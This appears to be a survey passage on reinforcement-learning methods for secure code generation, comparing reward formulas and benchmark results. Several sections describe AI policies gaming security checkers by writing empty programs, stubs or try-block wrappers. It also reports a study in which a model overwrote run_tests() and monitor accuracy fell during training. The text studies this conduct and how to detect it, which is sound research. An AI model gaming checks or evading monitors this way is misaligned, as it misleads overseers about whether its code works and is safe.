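LPO and SRCode both assume that a program's security depends on a small, identifiable part of it. For SQL injection this is usually true. It is less clear for a missing authorisation check:

```python
def delete_account(db, user, account_id):
    if account_id not in user.account_ids:
        raise PermissionError
    db.delete("accounts", account_id)
```

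The insecure version lacks the two middle lines, so every token in it also appears in the secure version. LPO's comparison would mark nothing in it, and the second half of Δ would disappear, leaving the insecure program with no contribution to the preference loss. The model would only learn to imitate the missing check more strongly. That still helps, because making `if` more probable at that point makes `db.delete` less probable there. DPO, though less targeted, would directly lower the probability of going straight to the deletion.

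The two lines sit in one place in the code, but whether they belong there depends on the rest of the application. A policy trained only on the marked lines may learn to add an ownership check to any function that deletes data, even one meant for administrators.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* partly concedes the point, saying that vulnerabilities seldom come directly from a single token and more often come from missing logic, weak conditions or misused resources. SRCode therefore applies its penalty to the whole program and its bonus to particular tokens. When the vulnerability is a missing check, however, the bonus can't help until the policy writes that check in at least one rollout, and the penalty applies equally to every line the policy did write.

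Localization can be counterproductive when a fault is spread over several functions. Suppose one function pastes a column name into an SQL command, and its caller first checks that the name is "name" or "price". In the insecure version, the caller skips this check, so LPO's comparison marks only the check. The function that pastes the name is unmarked in the secure program, so the imitation term makes it more probable. If the policy later writes the same function for a caller that doesn't check the name, it has written an SQL injection vulnerability.

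The experiments provide little evidence about such cases. The prompt for DiSCo asked for programs of 20 to 50 lines, PrimeVul+ consists of single functions, and the security tests for both methods use short, self-contained tasks. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) suggests aligning models on syntax trees instead of tokens. These trees represent code as nested statements and expressions, so a trainer could mark a whole condition or call, but a missing check has no branch in the insecure program's tree either. For injection faults, the mask could instead follow the path that an analyser traces from source to sink, which would cover both the caller and the function that pastes the name. Neither LPO nor SRCode does this.

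## Keeping the code working while making it safer

Even when the loss targets the right lines, the rest of the program may stop working. In online training, whether it keeps working depends on how the trainer combines the functional and security rewards for each rollout. The trainer can add the two scores, or multiply them so that a program gets credit for security only if it works. If the tasks have no unit tests, the trainer can reward a program for resembling the answer the model gave before security training.

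### Adding or multiplying

Take four rollouts for one task, with function and security each scored as in ReaL.

| Rollout | Functional | Security | Equal-weight sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and correct | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Secure and half correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Secure and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under GRPO, both columns lead to exactly the same update, although the product looks much stricter because it gives the first two programs zero. In this group, the product is twice the sum minus one, and GRPO's normalisation removes both the scaling and the shift. The advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51 in both cases.

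The two rules differ only when a group contains a vulnerable program that also fails some tests. The sum gives such a program credit for the tests it passes, while the product gives every vulnerable program zero. Suppose a group has an empty program and three vulnerable ones, of which one is correct, one is half correct and one fails every test. All four products are 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The sums are 0.5 for the correct program, 0.25 for the half-correct one, 0 for the one that fails every test and 0.5 for the empty one. The policy therefore learns to write working code, but the empty program gets the same advantage as the correct one.

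Groups like this are common when the starting model is weak. Before training, the smallest model that Yao and colleagues used for ReaL wrote working, secure programs for only 6 of 164 tasks. If every task had that chance of success, about 26 percent of groups of eight would contain a fully successful program, and the true share would be lower because some tasks are much harder than others. A product that counts partial test passes gives a signal somewhat more often than a gate that requires every test to pass.

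The ranking also depends on the weights. If security has weight α, the vulnerable program gets a reward of 1 − α and the empty one gets α, so they tie when α is one half. Below one half, the empty program ranks last. Below one third, the vulnerable program ranks above the one that is secure and half correct. For these four rollouts, a weight between one third and one half gives the most sensible order.

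Some gates avoid the tie without a carefully chosen weight. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares rewards for programs that should be both correct and fast. In its "two-gate" family, a program must be correct before its speed earns any credit, and a slow, correct program still scores above a wrong one. A security version would rank working, secure programs highest, working but vulnerable ones next, and broken ones last. The empty program would score lowest, but so would a secure program that is only half correct.

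*Ockhamareto* (2026) uses a different gate to train models that write short sets of unit tests. A rollout gets the bonus for brevity only if no other rollout in its group beats it on one goal while at least matching it on the other. If the same rule were applied to function and security, it would deny the empty program a bonus whenever another secure rollout passed at least one test. It wouldn't help in a group where the empty program was the only secure rollout.

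### What ReaL gains from both scores

Yao and colleagues also trained models with the unit-test reward alone and with the reward from their vulnerability detector alone, to see what each of ReaL's two equally weighted rewards contributes. These are the results on SecCodePLT+.

| Model size and reward | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, untrained | 12.8% | 36.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 billion, tests only | 73.2% | 14.0% | 8.5% |
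| 0.5 billion, detector only | 7.3% | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 billion, tests and detector | 58.5% | 79.9% | 39.6% |
| 7 billion, untrained | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| 7 billion, tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| 7 billion, detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| 7 billion, tests and detector | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

With either the test reward or the detector reward alone, the largest model wrote a program that was both working and secure for 47 of the 164 tasks. Training with both rewards raised this to 101. The model wrote four fewer working programs than with the test reward alone, and one fewer secure program than with the detector reward alone, so there was little trade-off between the two goals on these tasks.

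Training on tests alone cut the largest model's security rate on SafeSQL from 88 to 6 percent, and the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 59 to 4 percent. Training with the detector alone raised that share to 64 percent, and training with both rewards raised it to 86 percent.

Training with only the security detector as a reward led some models, but not all, to write useless code. In early experiments on CyberSecEval tasks, Yao and colleagues found that the model produced empty programs or nothing but comments. In the comparison above, the smallest model lost nearly half of its few working programs, but the largest gained some. Perhaps the larger model already wrote secure queries often enough for training to reinforce them before it generated any emptier code. The smallest model lost a larger share of its working programs when the researchers replaced the security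 detector with MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations. With that reward alone, 99.8 percent of its programs passed MyPy, but the share that worked fell from 19.7 percent to 4.4 percent.

The mixed reward also gives partial credit to many failed programs. The largest model still failed on 63 tasks. In 35 of them the program was secure but did not work correctly, and in 23 it worked but was vulnerable. Either kind of program earns at least 0.5 as long as it runs.

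Adding more goals to a summed reward makes this harder to control. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds up scores for syntax, closeness to the original model, optional task-specific goals, and the findings of Ruff, a Python checker that reports style problems and possible vulnerabilities. A policy can raise a score like Ruff's by fixing style problems without making its code safer.

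### Partial credit in SecureCodeRL

If nearly every program fails all its tests, even a sum gives the policy little to learn about function. Sijwali and Saha faced this problem with programming-contest exercises. By their rough count, 60 percent of failures came from printing the wrong output and 25 percent from printing nothing, often because the program computed an answer and never printed it. Their functional score therefore rises in stages:

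- 0.2 for valid Python
- 0.4 for a program that also runs without an error
- 0.6 for one that also prints something
- 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed, for one that passes any

The full reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a Bandit security score, which is 1 for a program with no findings.

The stages bring back the problem with the empty program. An empty file is valid Python and runs without an error, so it earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. A single `print("x")` earns 0.76, while a program that passes every test but gets the worst possible security score earns only 0.60. One way to limit this would be to give credit for running and printing only to programs above a minimum length.

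Sijwali and Saha describe their study as a pilot, and it is too small to show whether the policy would take this route. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, first by imitation and then with three variants of PPO, and tested each version on 20 prompts. The imitation-trained model wrote valid Python for 9 prompts. Two PPO variants did worse, with 3 and 5. The third, which continued training from an earlier PPO model, wrote valid Python for 12 prompts and was the only version to pass any tests, which it did on one prompt. Sijwali and Saha list the comparisons the study lacks, including one between partial credit and a plain pass-or-fail reward.

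The evaluation can't test the security term at all, because Bandit flagged none of the 80 programs, which is no surprise with contest exercises.

Some of the clean results also came from programs that Bandit couldn't analyse. Eleven of the imitation-trained model's 20 programs weren't valid Python, yet all 20 counted as secure. The same seems to have happened in a larger test of untrained models. StarCoder2-7B had the best security rate, 99.7 percent, but wrote valid Python only 20 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had the worst rate, 96.3 percent, and wrote valid Python 83 percent of the time.

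### Using the old answer in place of tests

SecCoderX has no unit tests for its training tasks because Wu and colleagues considered them too expensive to write. They also rejected using language models to judge whether the code works, because commercial models cost too much and open ones were unreliable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends similarity measures for vulnerability repair in such cases, and SecCoderX applies the same idea to writing new programs.

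Before training, the model answers every task once, taking the most probable token at each step. During training, each rollout is scored against that old answer:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

- **r_fmt** is 1 if the program is correctly marked off as a code block, and 0 otherwise.
- **r_vul** is 2 if the vulnerability reward model passes the program, and 0 otherwise.
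- **r_len** is 1 if the program is between 30 percent shorter and 50 percent longer than the old answer, by number of lines. It is −0.5 if the program is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 beyond either limit.
- **r_ast** is the share of the old answer's syntax tree that reappears in the new program, from 0 to 1. It ignores the names of variables and functions.

The last term in the formula, the interaction, combines the security verdict with the two measures of similarity. An empty program in the right format earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × (1 + 0) = −3. A vulnerable program identical to the old answer earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A secure program of similar length that keeps 80 percent of the old structure earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6.

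This reward separates the empty program from the vulnerable one, unlike the equal-weight sum and the product. But it can't distinguish the two secure programs in the four-rollout example. If each keeps 80 percent of the old structure, the half-correct program and the correct one both earn 7.6.

The structural similarity measure also does not detect some small changes that matter. Replacing `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load` changes only a name, so the similarity stays at 1 and the secure program gets the maximum reward of 8. This suits a reward meant to encourage small fixes. However, a program that searches the wrong database column may differ from the old answer only in its query text, so its similarity also stays at 1.

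The old answer may be wrong, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed about 60 percent of the unit tests on CWEval before training. A policy that stays close to such answers will tend to keep their errors, and correcting them earns no extra reward. ReaL's use of unit tests in training more than doubled the same model's share of working programs on SecCodePLT+, but it required tests for every training task.

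Offline methods can keep code working in similar ways. *DeepGuard* (2026) trains on pairs of secure and vulnerable code and adds two terms to its security loss. One is ordinary next-token training on the secure examples, much like LPO's imitation term. The other penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from the original model's.

### When the length term is negative

The interaction term works as intended only while the length score is positive. With a for similarity, a correctly formatted program earns the following.

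| Length compared with the old answer | Vulnerable | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter to 50% longer | 2 | 6 + 2a |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 0.5 | 1.5 − a |
| Beyond either limit | −1 | −3 − 4a |

In the bottom row, where programs have the wrong length, the formula always scores a secure program below a vulnerable one. The penalty also grows as a program keeps more of the old structure, when it should shrink.

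Suppose the old answer is a six-line function that needs a four-line check to be safe. Adding the check makes the program 67 percent longer, so its length score is −2. If the new program keeps 80 percent of the old structure, it earns −6.2. The unchanged vulnerable function earns 2 and the empty program earns −3, so the working, secure program scores lowest of the three.

This probably happens too rarely to ruin training. The secure programs in DiSCo's pairs average only 15 percent more lines than the insecure ones. Wu and colleagues also drop tasks whose old answer has fewer than five lines, where a short check would most often break the limit. Fixes that need a lot of new code, such as adding a missing permission system, are most likely to break it.

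A simple fix would be to apply the interaction term only when the length score is positive. A secure program that is too long would then earn 1, more than the −1 for a vulnerable program of the same length. The empty program would also earn 1, still less than the 2 for leaving the old answer unchanged.

### SecCoderX's results

Wu and colleagues trained three models and compared them with two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. The table gives ESR averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval. ESR counts only the share of secure programs that work.

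| Model | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.96 | 17.15 | 11.60 | 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.44 | 19.49 | 13.08 | 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.45 | 20.15 | 20.53 | 35.82 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 10 percent is relative. For the largest Qwen model, ESR rose by 3.4 points. The model's security rate rose from 47.6 to 54.0 percent, while its functional rate fell from 57.3 to 56.3 percent. Its first-attempt score on HumanEval+, a set of ordinary coding exercises, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent.

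Most of that model's gain in ESR comes from CyberSecEval, where ESR rose from 32.0 to 37.3. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored how well each program worked on that benchmark. ESR on CWEval, which uses unit tests, rose from 32.9 to 34.3, a gain of fewer than two of the 119 tasks. CodeLlama's ESR on CWEval fell by about one task, while the smaller Qwen model's rose by nearly five.

Wu and colleagues defend the Gemini scores on two grounds. They checked 50 programs by hand and report that Gemini was right in "the vast majority of cases", but give no number. They also say that Gemini and the unit tests rank the methods in nearly the same order. This is true for two of the models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SecCoderX's functional score was two points above the untrained model's when judged by Gemini, but four points below it on the unit tests.

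### The re-tests of ProSec and SafeCoder

ProSec's falls in ESR are hard to reconcile with the claim by Xu and colleagues that it preserves general coding ability. The re-test could be part of the explanation. No ProSec version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was available, so Wu and colleagues trained one on pairs that ProSec had built for CodeLlama, which meant that Qwen learned from CodeLlama's mistakes instead of its own.

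That can't explain why CodeLlama's ESR fell by 42 percent. The Gemini judge can't explain it either, because CodeLlama's functional rate on CWEval's unit tests also fell, from 42.5 to 27.4 percent.

Both claims can be true, because they concern different tasks. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, ProSec left CodeLlama's first-attempt score on HumanEval+ at 25.98 percent and raised its score on another set of exercises, MBPP+, by about a point. The loss of functionality appears on tasks that invite a vulnerability, which ordinary exercises don't cover. However, the share of HumanEval+ problems that CodeLlama solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 57 to 35 percent, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

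Other researchers have also found that SafeCoder can reduce performance, though not for every model. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* found that SafeCoder lowered the share of working, secure programs on CWEval's Python tasks for all three models tested, by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 8 for DeepSeek-Coder and 10 for CodeLlama. In Yao and colleagues' tests on SafeSQL, SafeCoder lowered the largest model's joint score from 59 to 44 percent but raised the scores of the two smaller models. The largest model already wrote mostly secure queries, so it had less room for security gains to offset its loss of functionality.

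### Which parts of the reward helped

Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B several times, leaving out a different part of the reward each time. Subtracting ESR from the functional rate gives the credit for code that works but is vulnerable.

| Reward | Secure | Functional rate | ESR | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 24.8 |
| Full reward | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 | 20.5 |
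| Without the security verdict | 48.1 | 59.7 | 33.2 | 26.5 |
| Without length | 48.3 | 57.1 | 33.5 | 23.6 |
| Without similarity | 56.0 | 50.8 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| Without format | 55.4 | 54.6 | 36.4 | 18.2 |

The full reward reduced working but vulnerable code (the last column) by 4.3 points and increased working, secure code (ESR) by 3.4 points, so the gain offset most of the loss. ProSec's version of the same model lost 8 points of working but vulnerable code and 12 points of working, secure code.

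The similarity term is meant to keep programs working, and removing it lowered the functional rate by 5.6 points. But ESR rose by half a point, so the extra working programs that the term preserved were all vulnerable. For a team that only values code that is both secure and working, the term brought no measurable benefit on these tasks. It may still help on ordinary tasks, which this comparison doesn't cover. The rise in ESR is too small to show that training is better without the term.

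Wu and colleagues added the length term to discourage empty programs, but removing it hurt security and slightly improved function. They suggest that without a limit on length, the policy has too many kinds of program to explore and finds fewer small fixes. The models trained without the term did not start returning empty code in large numbers, since that would have made the functional rate collapse.

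### Weights that change during training

Two rewards with equal weights can still influence training unequally. *Two is better than one* (2026), which studies other kinds of reward, points out that when trainers add two rewards and then normalise the total, the one that varies more dominates. Suppose half the programs in a group are secure, so the security scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Nearly all the programs in the group pass most of their tests, so the functional scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal weights, security then has five times the influence on the update.

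*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. If a task has two rollouts, both broken and only one secure, GRPO gives the secure one an advantage of +1. It gives the same +1 to a rollout that is secure and working when the other is neither. GDPO gives +1 in the first case and +2 in the second, so a program that is better on both counts is reinforced more strongly. In the four-rollout example, GDPO changes very little, moving the empty program just below the vulnerable one. Its drawback for security is that a single false alarm in a group keeps its full effect however much the programs differ in function.

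Another approach sets a minimum for one goal and lets the weight adjust to meet it. A trainer could maximise security on condition that the average functional score stays above a target c. The reward becomes the security reward plus λ times the functional reward, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and after each batch

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \text{average functional score})\big)$$

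Here η sets how fast the weight changes. With a target of 0.75, η = 2 and a starting weight of λ = 1, a batch that averages 0.60 raises the weight on functionality to 1.3. If a later batch averages 0.85, the weight falls to 1.1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of alternating update as standard practice for constrained training of language models. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) applies it to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with limits on how many questions the model may ask a user before answering and how many turns it may take.

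Neither paper's limits concern security. For secure code, it would matter a great deal which tasks the average covers. If the trainer tested whether programs work using ordinary exercises, a model like ProSec's CodeLlama could meet the target even if the programs it wrote for security tasks stopped working.

### The same sum with better security rewards

Even a good rule for combining rewards depends on the security reward used. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) kept ReaL's equal-weight sum and its SecCodePLT+ tasks and changed only the security reward. Their method, FALCON, runs scripted attacks on each program and fails it if an attack visibly succeeds. They compared it with ReaL's detector and with SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code. They also tested the average of each pair of these three rewards.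 The table shows the share of held-out tasks with a program that passed both the unit tests and the benchmark's own security tests, which none of the security rewards used.

| Security reward | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| ReaL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and ReaL's detector | 57.3% | 70.9% |
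| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

For the larger model, ReaL's 57 percent is close to the 62 percent that Yao and colleagues measured with their own detector, so most of that result holds up under a different check. For the smaller model, ReaL's result is far below their 60 percent. The training also differed, since Yao and colleagues used PPO and this comparison used GRPO. FALCON has an advantage in this comparison because its reward and the final security tests both judge a program by running it.

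FALCON's reward is also deliberately lenient, to keep programs working. A program loses the security reward only if a fixed rule finds evidence of a successful attack. If the evidence is unclear, or no attack gives a usable result, the program gets the full security reward. Le and colleagues explain that repeated false alarms would teach the policy to write over-defensive code that works less well. Yao and colleagues made the opposite choice for ReaL's detector. An empty function survives every attack, so it still earns 0.5 under FALCON, and only the unit tests give a working program a higher reward.

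## Detecting and preventing the gaming of weak checkers

A program must produce the right answer to pass a unit test, but it can pass a security check by giving the checker nothing to report. The easiest way to do that is to leave code out. Deleting `cur.execute` from the pasted product search removes the SQL injection, just as using a query placeholder would. Deleting code also rarely creates a new fault, unless the deleted lines were the safeguard. If the reward depends on the checker alone, a policy that rarely writes secure queries can get the maximum reward by writing no queries.

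The gaming of weak checkers is older than language models. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) recounts an example from GenProg, a 2012 tool that evolves programs by changing them and keeping the best. When the task was to sort a list, GenProg's program returned an empty list. This passed because the test checked only that the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted.

### Cases that researchers saw

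The clearest cases of gaming come from training with a live checker. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only when the checker found no problems, and it learned to write empty programs or only comments. Naik and colleagues trained a refiner to repair programs, but it learned to delete them.

In ReaL's later comparison of rewards, such programs would be among those that passed the detector but failed the unit tests, which the table counts across 164 SecCodePLT+ tasks.

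| Model size | Untrained | Trained on the detector alone | Trained on tests and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 53 | 140 | 66 |
| 3 billion | 37 | 128 | 40 |
| 7 billion | 46 | 90 | 35 |

At every model size, training on the detector alone at least roughly doubled the number of programs that passed the detector but failed their tests. These programs are not necessarily all empty, because a program that already failed its tests would join this group if training fixed a real flaw, such as by replacing a pasted query with a placeholder. The number of working programs fell from 46 to 26 for the middle model and fell similarly for the smallest, but it rose for the largest, so the largest model was not simply giving up on the tasks.

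On SafeSQL, the detector-only reward produced 100 percent clean code at every model size, and no model lost more than five working programs out of 85. A placeholder is as easy to write as a pasted string, so the policy could earn the full reward without gaming the detector. Gaming is probably a greater danger for weaknesses whose fixes are hard to write.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* describes a related case in offline training, where models trained without LPO's imitation term wrote incoherent or unparseable code. The researchers call this reward hacking, but no analyser was used in this stage of training, so the policy can't have been responding to one. Without the imitation term, nothing keeps the unmarked part of a program coherent, and the misleadingly good security score was a side effect.

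The researchers kept only the code that parsed and reported the insecure share of those programs, but nonsense that parsed could still count as secure. This version's low insecurity rate could therefore reflect better code or more nonsense, so it's hard to say how much the rate flatters the model.

The fully trained LPO models had a milder habit of adding needless `try` blocks and wrapper functions. They may have learned this from their training pairs, since the secure half of the TLS example has a `try` block that the insecure half lacks. In that case, they were imitating the training data. The habit would be gaming only if the extra code raised the score without making the program safer.

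Tessa and colleagues hypothesize in their position paper that models could score well on security by writing stubs (functions with little or nothing in them). ReaL's early runs confirm this for security rewards. Dai and colleagues found "garbage code" in their re-tests, which shows that useless programs can also pass when no security reward was involved.

### Suspicions that still need a test

Other forms of gaming are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. For example, Tessa and colleagues attribute CodeQL's failure to flag an unsafe `pickle` call to a `try` block. If they are right, a policy rewarded for passing CodeQL could learn to wrap dangerous calls in `try`. Their explanation would be easy to test by taking programs that CodeQL flags, moving the dangerous call inside a `try` block, and running CodeQL again.

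A policy might also shift to libraries that the analyser has no rules for. Suppose the analyser treats `cur.execute` as a sink but doesn't cover the equivalent function in a little-used database package. A query built by concatenating strings and sent through that package earns the full security reward. Yao and colleagues warn that models can exploit patterns in security rules to evade detection. They aim the warning at methods that work without training, but it applies equally to their own detector.

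The closest observation again comes from LPO, whose models sometimes used wrappers in place of simple calls from libraries with a bad security record. This is a change in library use, but it doesn't show that the wrappers were vulnerable. A trainer could look for harmful drift by listing the imports and function calls that become more common during training and checking which ones the analyser has rules for.

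A policy trained with a language-model judge may learn to write code that the judge labels secure even when it isn't. SecCoderX's judge already passes roughly one vulnerable program in five. In their study of vulnerability detectors, Li and colleagues found that models often named the right type of weakness but pointed to the wrong code, so a verdict needn't depend on the faulty line. Exploitation of the judge can't have dominated SecCoderX's training, because the judge's reward raised security by about six points on benchmarks that the judge didn't grade. A smaller amount could have gone unnoticed. Wu and colleagues would have looked for it as a gap between the judge's pass rate, rising during training, and the results of an independent check on the same programs.

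### False alarms and lost skill

A security score can rise without any gain in security even when the policy isn't gaming the checker. Suppose an analyser flags `subprocess.run("ls -l", shell=True)`, although the command is hard-coded and safe. A policy that learns to avoid this call because of the false alarm will earn a higher reward without making the code any safer.

Here the checker wrongly failed a safe program. Gaming depends on the opposite mistake, passing a program that is vulnerable or useless. To tell the two mistakes apart, someone has to read flagged programs from before training as well as clean ones from after it. This is especially important for ReaL's results, because its detector is designed to tolerate false alarms.

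Loss of skill can also look like gaming. Training with updates that are too large, or for too long, can leave a model unable to write valid code, and a checker that passes broken programs will still score it highly, even though the reward never encouraged broken code. This probably happened in Sijwali and Saha's pilot, where two PPO variants wrote valid Python less often than the imitation-trained model. If Bandit passed nearly everything during training, as it did in the evaluation, valid and broken programs got equal security scores, so the security reward can't have pushed the policy towards broken ones.

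A control run would show whether the broken programs come from gaming the checker or from another cause. The trainer keeps every setting the same but shuffles the security scores among the rollouts in each group, so the scores no longer depend on the code. If broken programs still appear, gaming isn't the explanation.

Ordinary coding exercises also help show whether a model has lost coding skill in general or has a narrower problem. A model trained with LPO without its imitation term solved far fewer of them, which suggests a general loss of skill. ProSec's CodeLlama kept its first-attempt score on HumanEval+, but more of its programs failed on tasks that tend to elicit vulnerable code, so its problem was more specific.

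### How gaming hides in a score

Suppose a model writes 100 programs before security training and 100 after. Before training, 70 are valid and clean, 28 are valid but flagged, and 2 are empty or broken. After training, 65 are valid and clean, 10 are valid but flagged, and 25 are empty or broken. The security rate depends on how the empty or broken programs are counted.

| Empty and broken programs | Before | After |
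|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 72% | 90% |
| Dropped from the count | 71% | 87% |
| Count as failures | 70% | 65% |

Training was a success by the first two rules but did slight harm by the third, because the model now writes five fewer programs that anyone could use safely. Dropping the broken programs favours a model that breaks mainly on the tasks where it used to be insecure. In this example, it removes 25 programs after training and 2 before.

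Published results treat invalid programs differently. LPO's insecurity rate excludes them, while Sijwali and Saha count them as safe. All four of Sijwali and Saha's trained models scored 100 percent on security, but if invalid programs counted as failures, the scores would be 45, 15, 25 and 60 percent. Among their untrained models, StarCoder2-7B would fall from first place to last, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B would rise from last to first.

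An average reward can be just as uninformative. In the same pilot, the imitation-trained model and the PPO variant with three valid programs both averaged 0.40, which is exactly what a perfect security score contributes to the total. (The partial credit for valid Python should have raised both averages, so the reported figures seem to leave it out.)

Even the strictest rule in the table can overstate a model's performance. A function that consists only of `return []` is valid and has no security faults, so it passes. If 20 of the 65 clean programs are stubs like this, only 45 are any good, and unit tests are needed to find that out.

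### What to watch during training

The remedy for a misleading total is to record several measures on the same fixed set of prompts, before training and at regular intervals during it.

| Measure | Warning sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that parse | Falls while the security reward rises | General loss of skill |
| Length, without comments or blank lines | A cluster of very short programs, or steady growth | Simpler code, or safeguards that are really needed |
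| Unit tests | Fewer passes while the security reward rises | Honest fixes that break a feature |
| A second checker, never used in training | No change while the training checker's score rises | False alarms in the training checker, or gaps in the second one |
| Reading the highest-scoring rollouts | Stubs, pointless wrappers, comments that claim safety | Habits copied from the training data |

The average program length can hide the problem when some programs become empty and others gain extra `try` blocks. If 25 of 100 programs become empty and the other 75 grow from 20 lines to 27, the average moves only from 20 to 20.25. A plot of all the lengths would show the empty programs.

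Besides Bandit, Sijwali and Saha used a crude counter of suspicious patterns. It found more of them in the PPO variant that wrote the most valid Python, while Bandit found none. They attributed the higher count to longer and more varied programs, which is plausible because more code gives a pattern more chances to match. Counting matches per line of code would have tested this explanation.

Reading rollouts by hand need not take long, because a small sample is often enough to reveal gaming. If 5 percent of the top-scoring programs are gamed, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 92 percent of the time. Some lower-scoring programs belong in the sample too, because attempts at gaming don't always succeed. Gabor and colleagues found agents that had hard-coded the answers to a few tests and still failed other tests they could see.

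### Comparisons from gamed unit tests

Most work on reward hacking in code concerns unit tests, and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) criticises some benchmarks for focusing on them too heavily. Gaming takes a different form with unit tests, because an empty program fails them, but the experiments on detecting and preventing it are more careful than any done so far with security checkers.

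Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents from 2025 a set of 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with most of the tests and permission to edit the files. They withheld up to ten tests per problem. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed every test, including the hidden ones. Adding a second checker of the same kind, as the hidden tests were, can therefore flag honest code and still miss bad code.

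GPT-5, used as a judge, did better, with one false alarm and no known misses on clearly specified problems. But people mainly reviewed solutions that some detector had already flagged, so they would probably have missed any hack that escaped every detector.

The agents cheated far more when the tests were wrong. In nine problems, the tests contradicted the task or accepted only one of many valid answers. One problem's description allows countless number pairs, but its test accepted only (20250126, 1). Depending on the agent, 22 to 44 percent of solutions to these nine problems had hard-coded answers, compared with at most 2.1 percent for the others. Nine problems is a small sample, and the agents weren't being trained on them. Still, the equivalent in security training is a task on which the analyser flags every honest answer, and a trainer could remove such tasks before the policy learns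 from them to game the analyser.

*Steering RL Training* tests remedies during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems and scored its answers by calling a function, `run_tests()`. They left a loophole that let the model replace this function with its own version. Before training, the model tried this, successfully or not, 0.09 percent of the time. After 200 updates, 79 percent of its answers passed only its own version of the tests.

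The researchers then added monitors to catch the hacks. When a monitor flagged a rollout, the researchers either reduced its reward (a penalty) or excluded it from the update (screening). With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9 percent with screening. Penalties worked better because they discouraged hacking, whereas related behaviors could still increase under screening.

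Accuracy was a poor guide to whether an imperfect monitor's penalties would prevent hacking. The kind of mistakes a monitor makes can matter more than the number. Hacking still emerged in one run with penalties from a monitor that made random errors 10 percent of the time. Penalties from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, prevented hacking in every run, although the probe was right only 80 percent of the time.

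These runs are also the closest thing to evidence that a policy can exploit a judge's blind spots. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified hacks with 67 percent accuracy before training but only about 50 percent during it. It still caught most hacks, so penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection, but they also fell on many legitimate programs, and the model learned less about coding.

In runs where the model started reward hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the run. In one of them, the model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In a run with the probe, misleading comments seemed to become more common, though this is based on a language model's summary of the outputs. The researchers had too few runs to establish that the model was learning to evade its monitors.

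Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. If gaming occurs in one in three runs, a team that trains once has a two-in-three chance of not seeing it.

### Remedies and how each can fail

ReaL penalises programs that won't run, which catches syntax errors but not an empty file, since that runs without error. A stricter rule gives credit for security only if the program passes at least one unit test. In the product search example, `return []` meets this requirement if one of the tests searches for a product the shop doesn't sell. Requiring every test to pass would prevent this, but a weak model would then get almost no rewards to learn from. And if the prompt includes examples of inputs and answers, the policy could hard-code those answers.

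A penalty for stubs has to be large enough to make up for the ones that go undetected. In one run of *Steering RL Training*, hacking still increased the average reward even though the monitor caught most of it. With equal weights on function and security, a stub that passes no tests scores 0.5. If a detector catches 90 percent of stubs and subtracts P from each, stubs score 0.5 − 0.9P on average. An honest attempt that is vulnerable and fails every test scores 0, so P must be above 0.56 for stubs to score lower on average.

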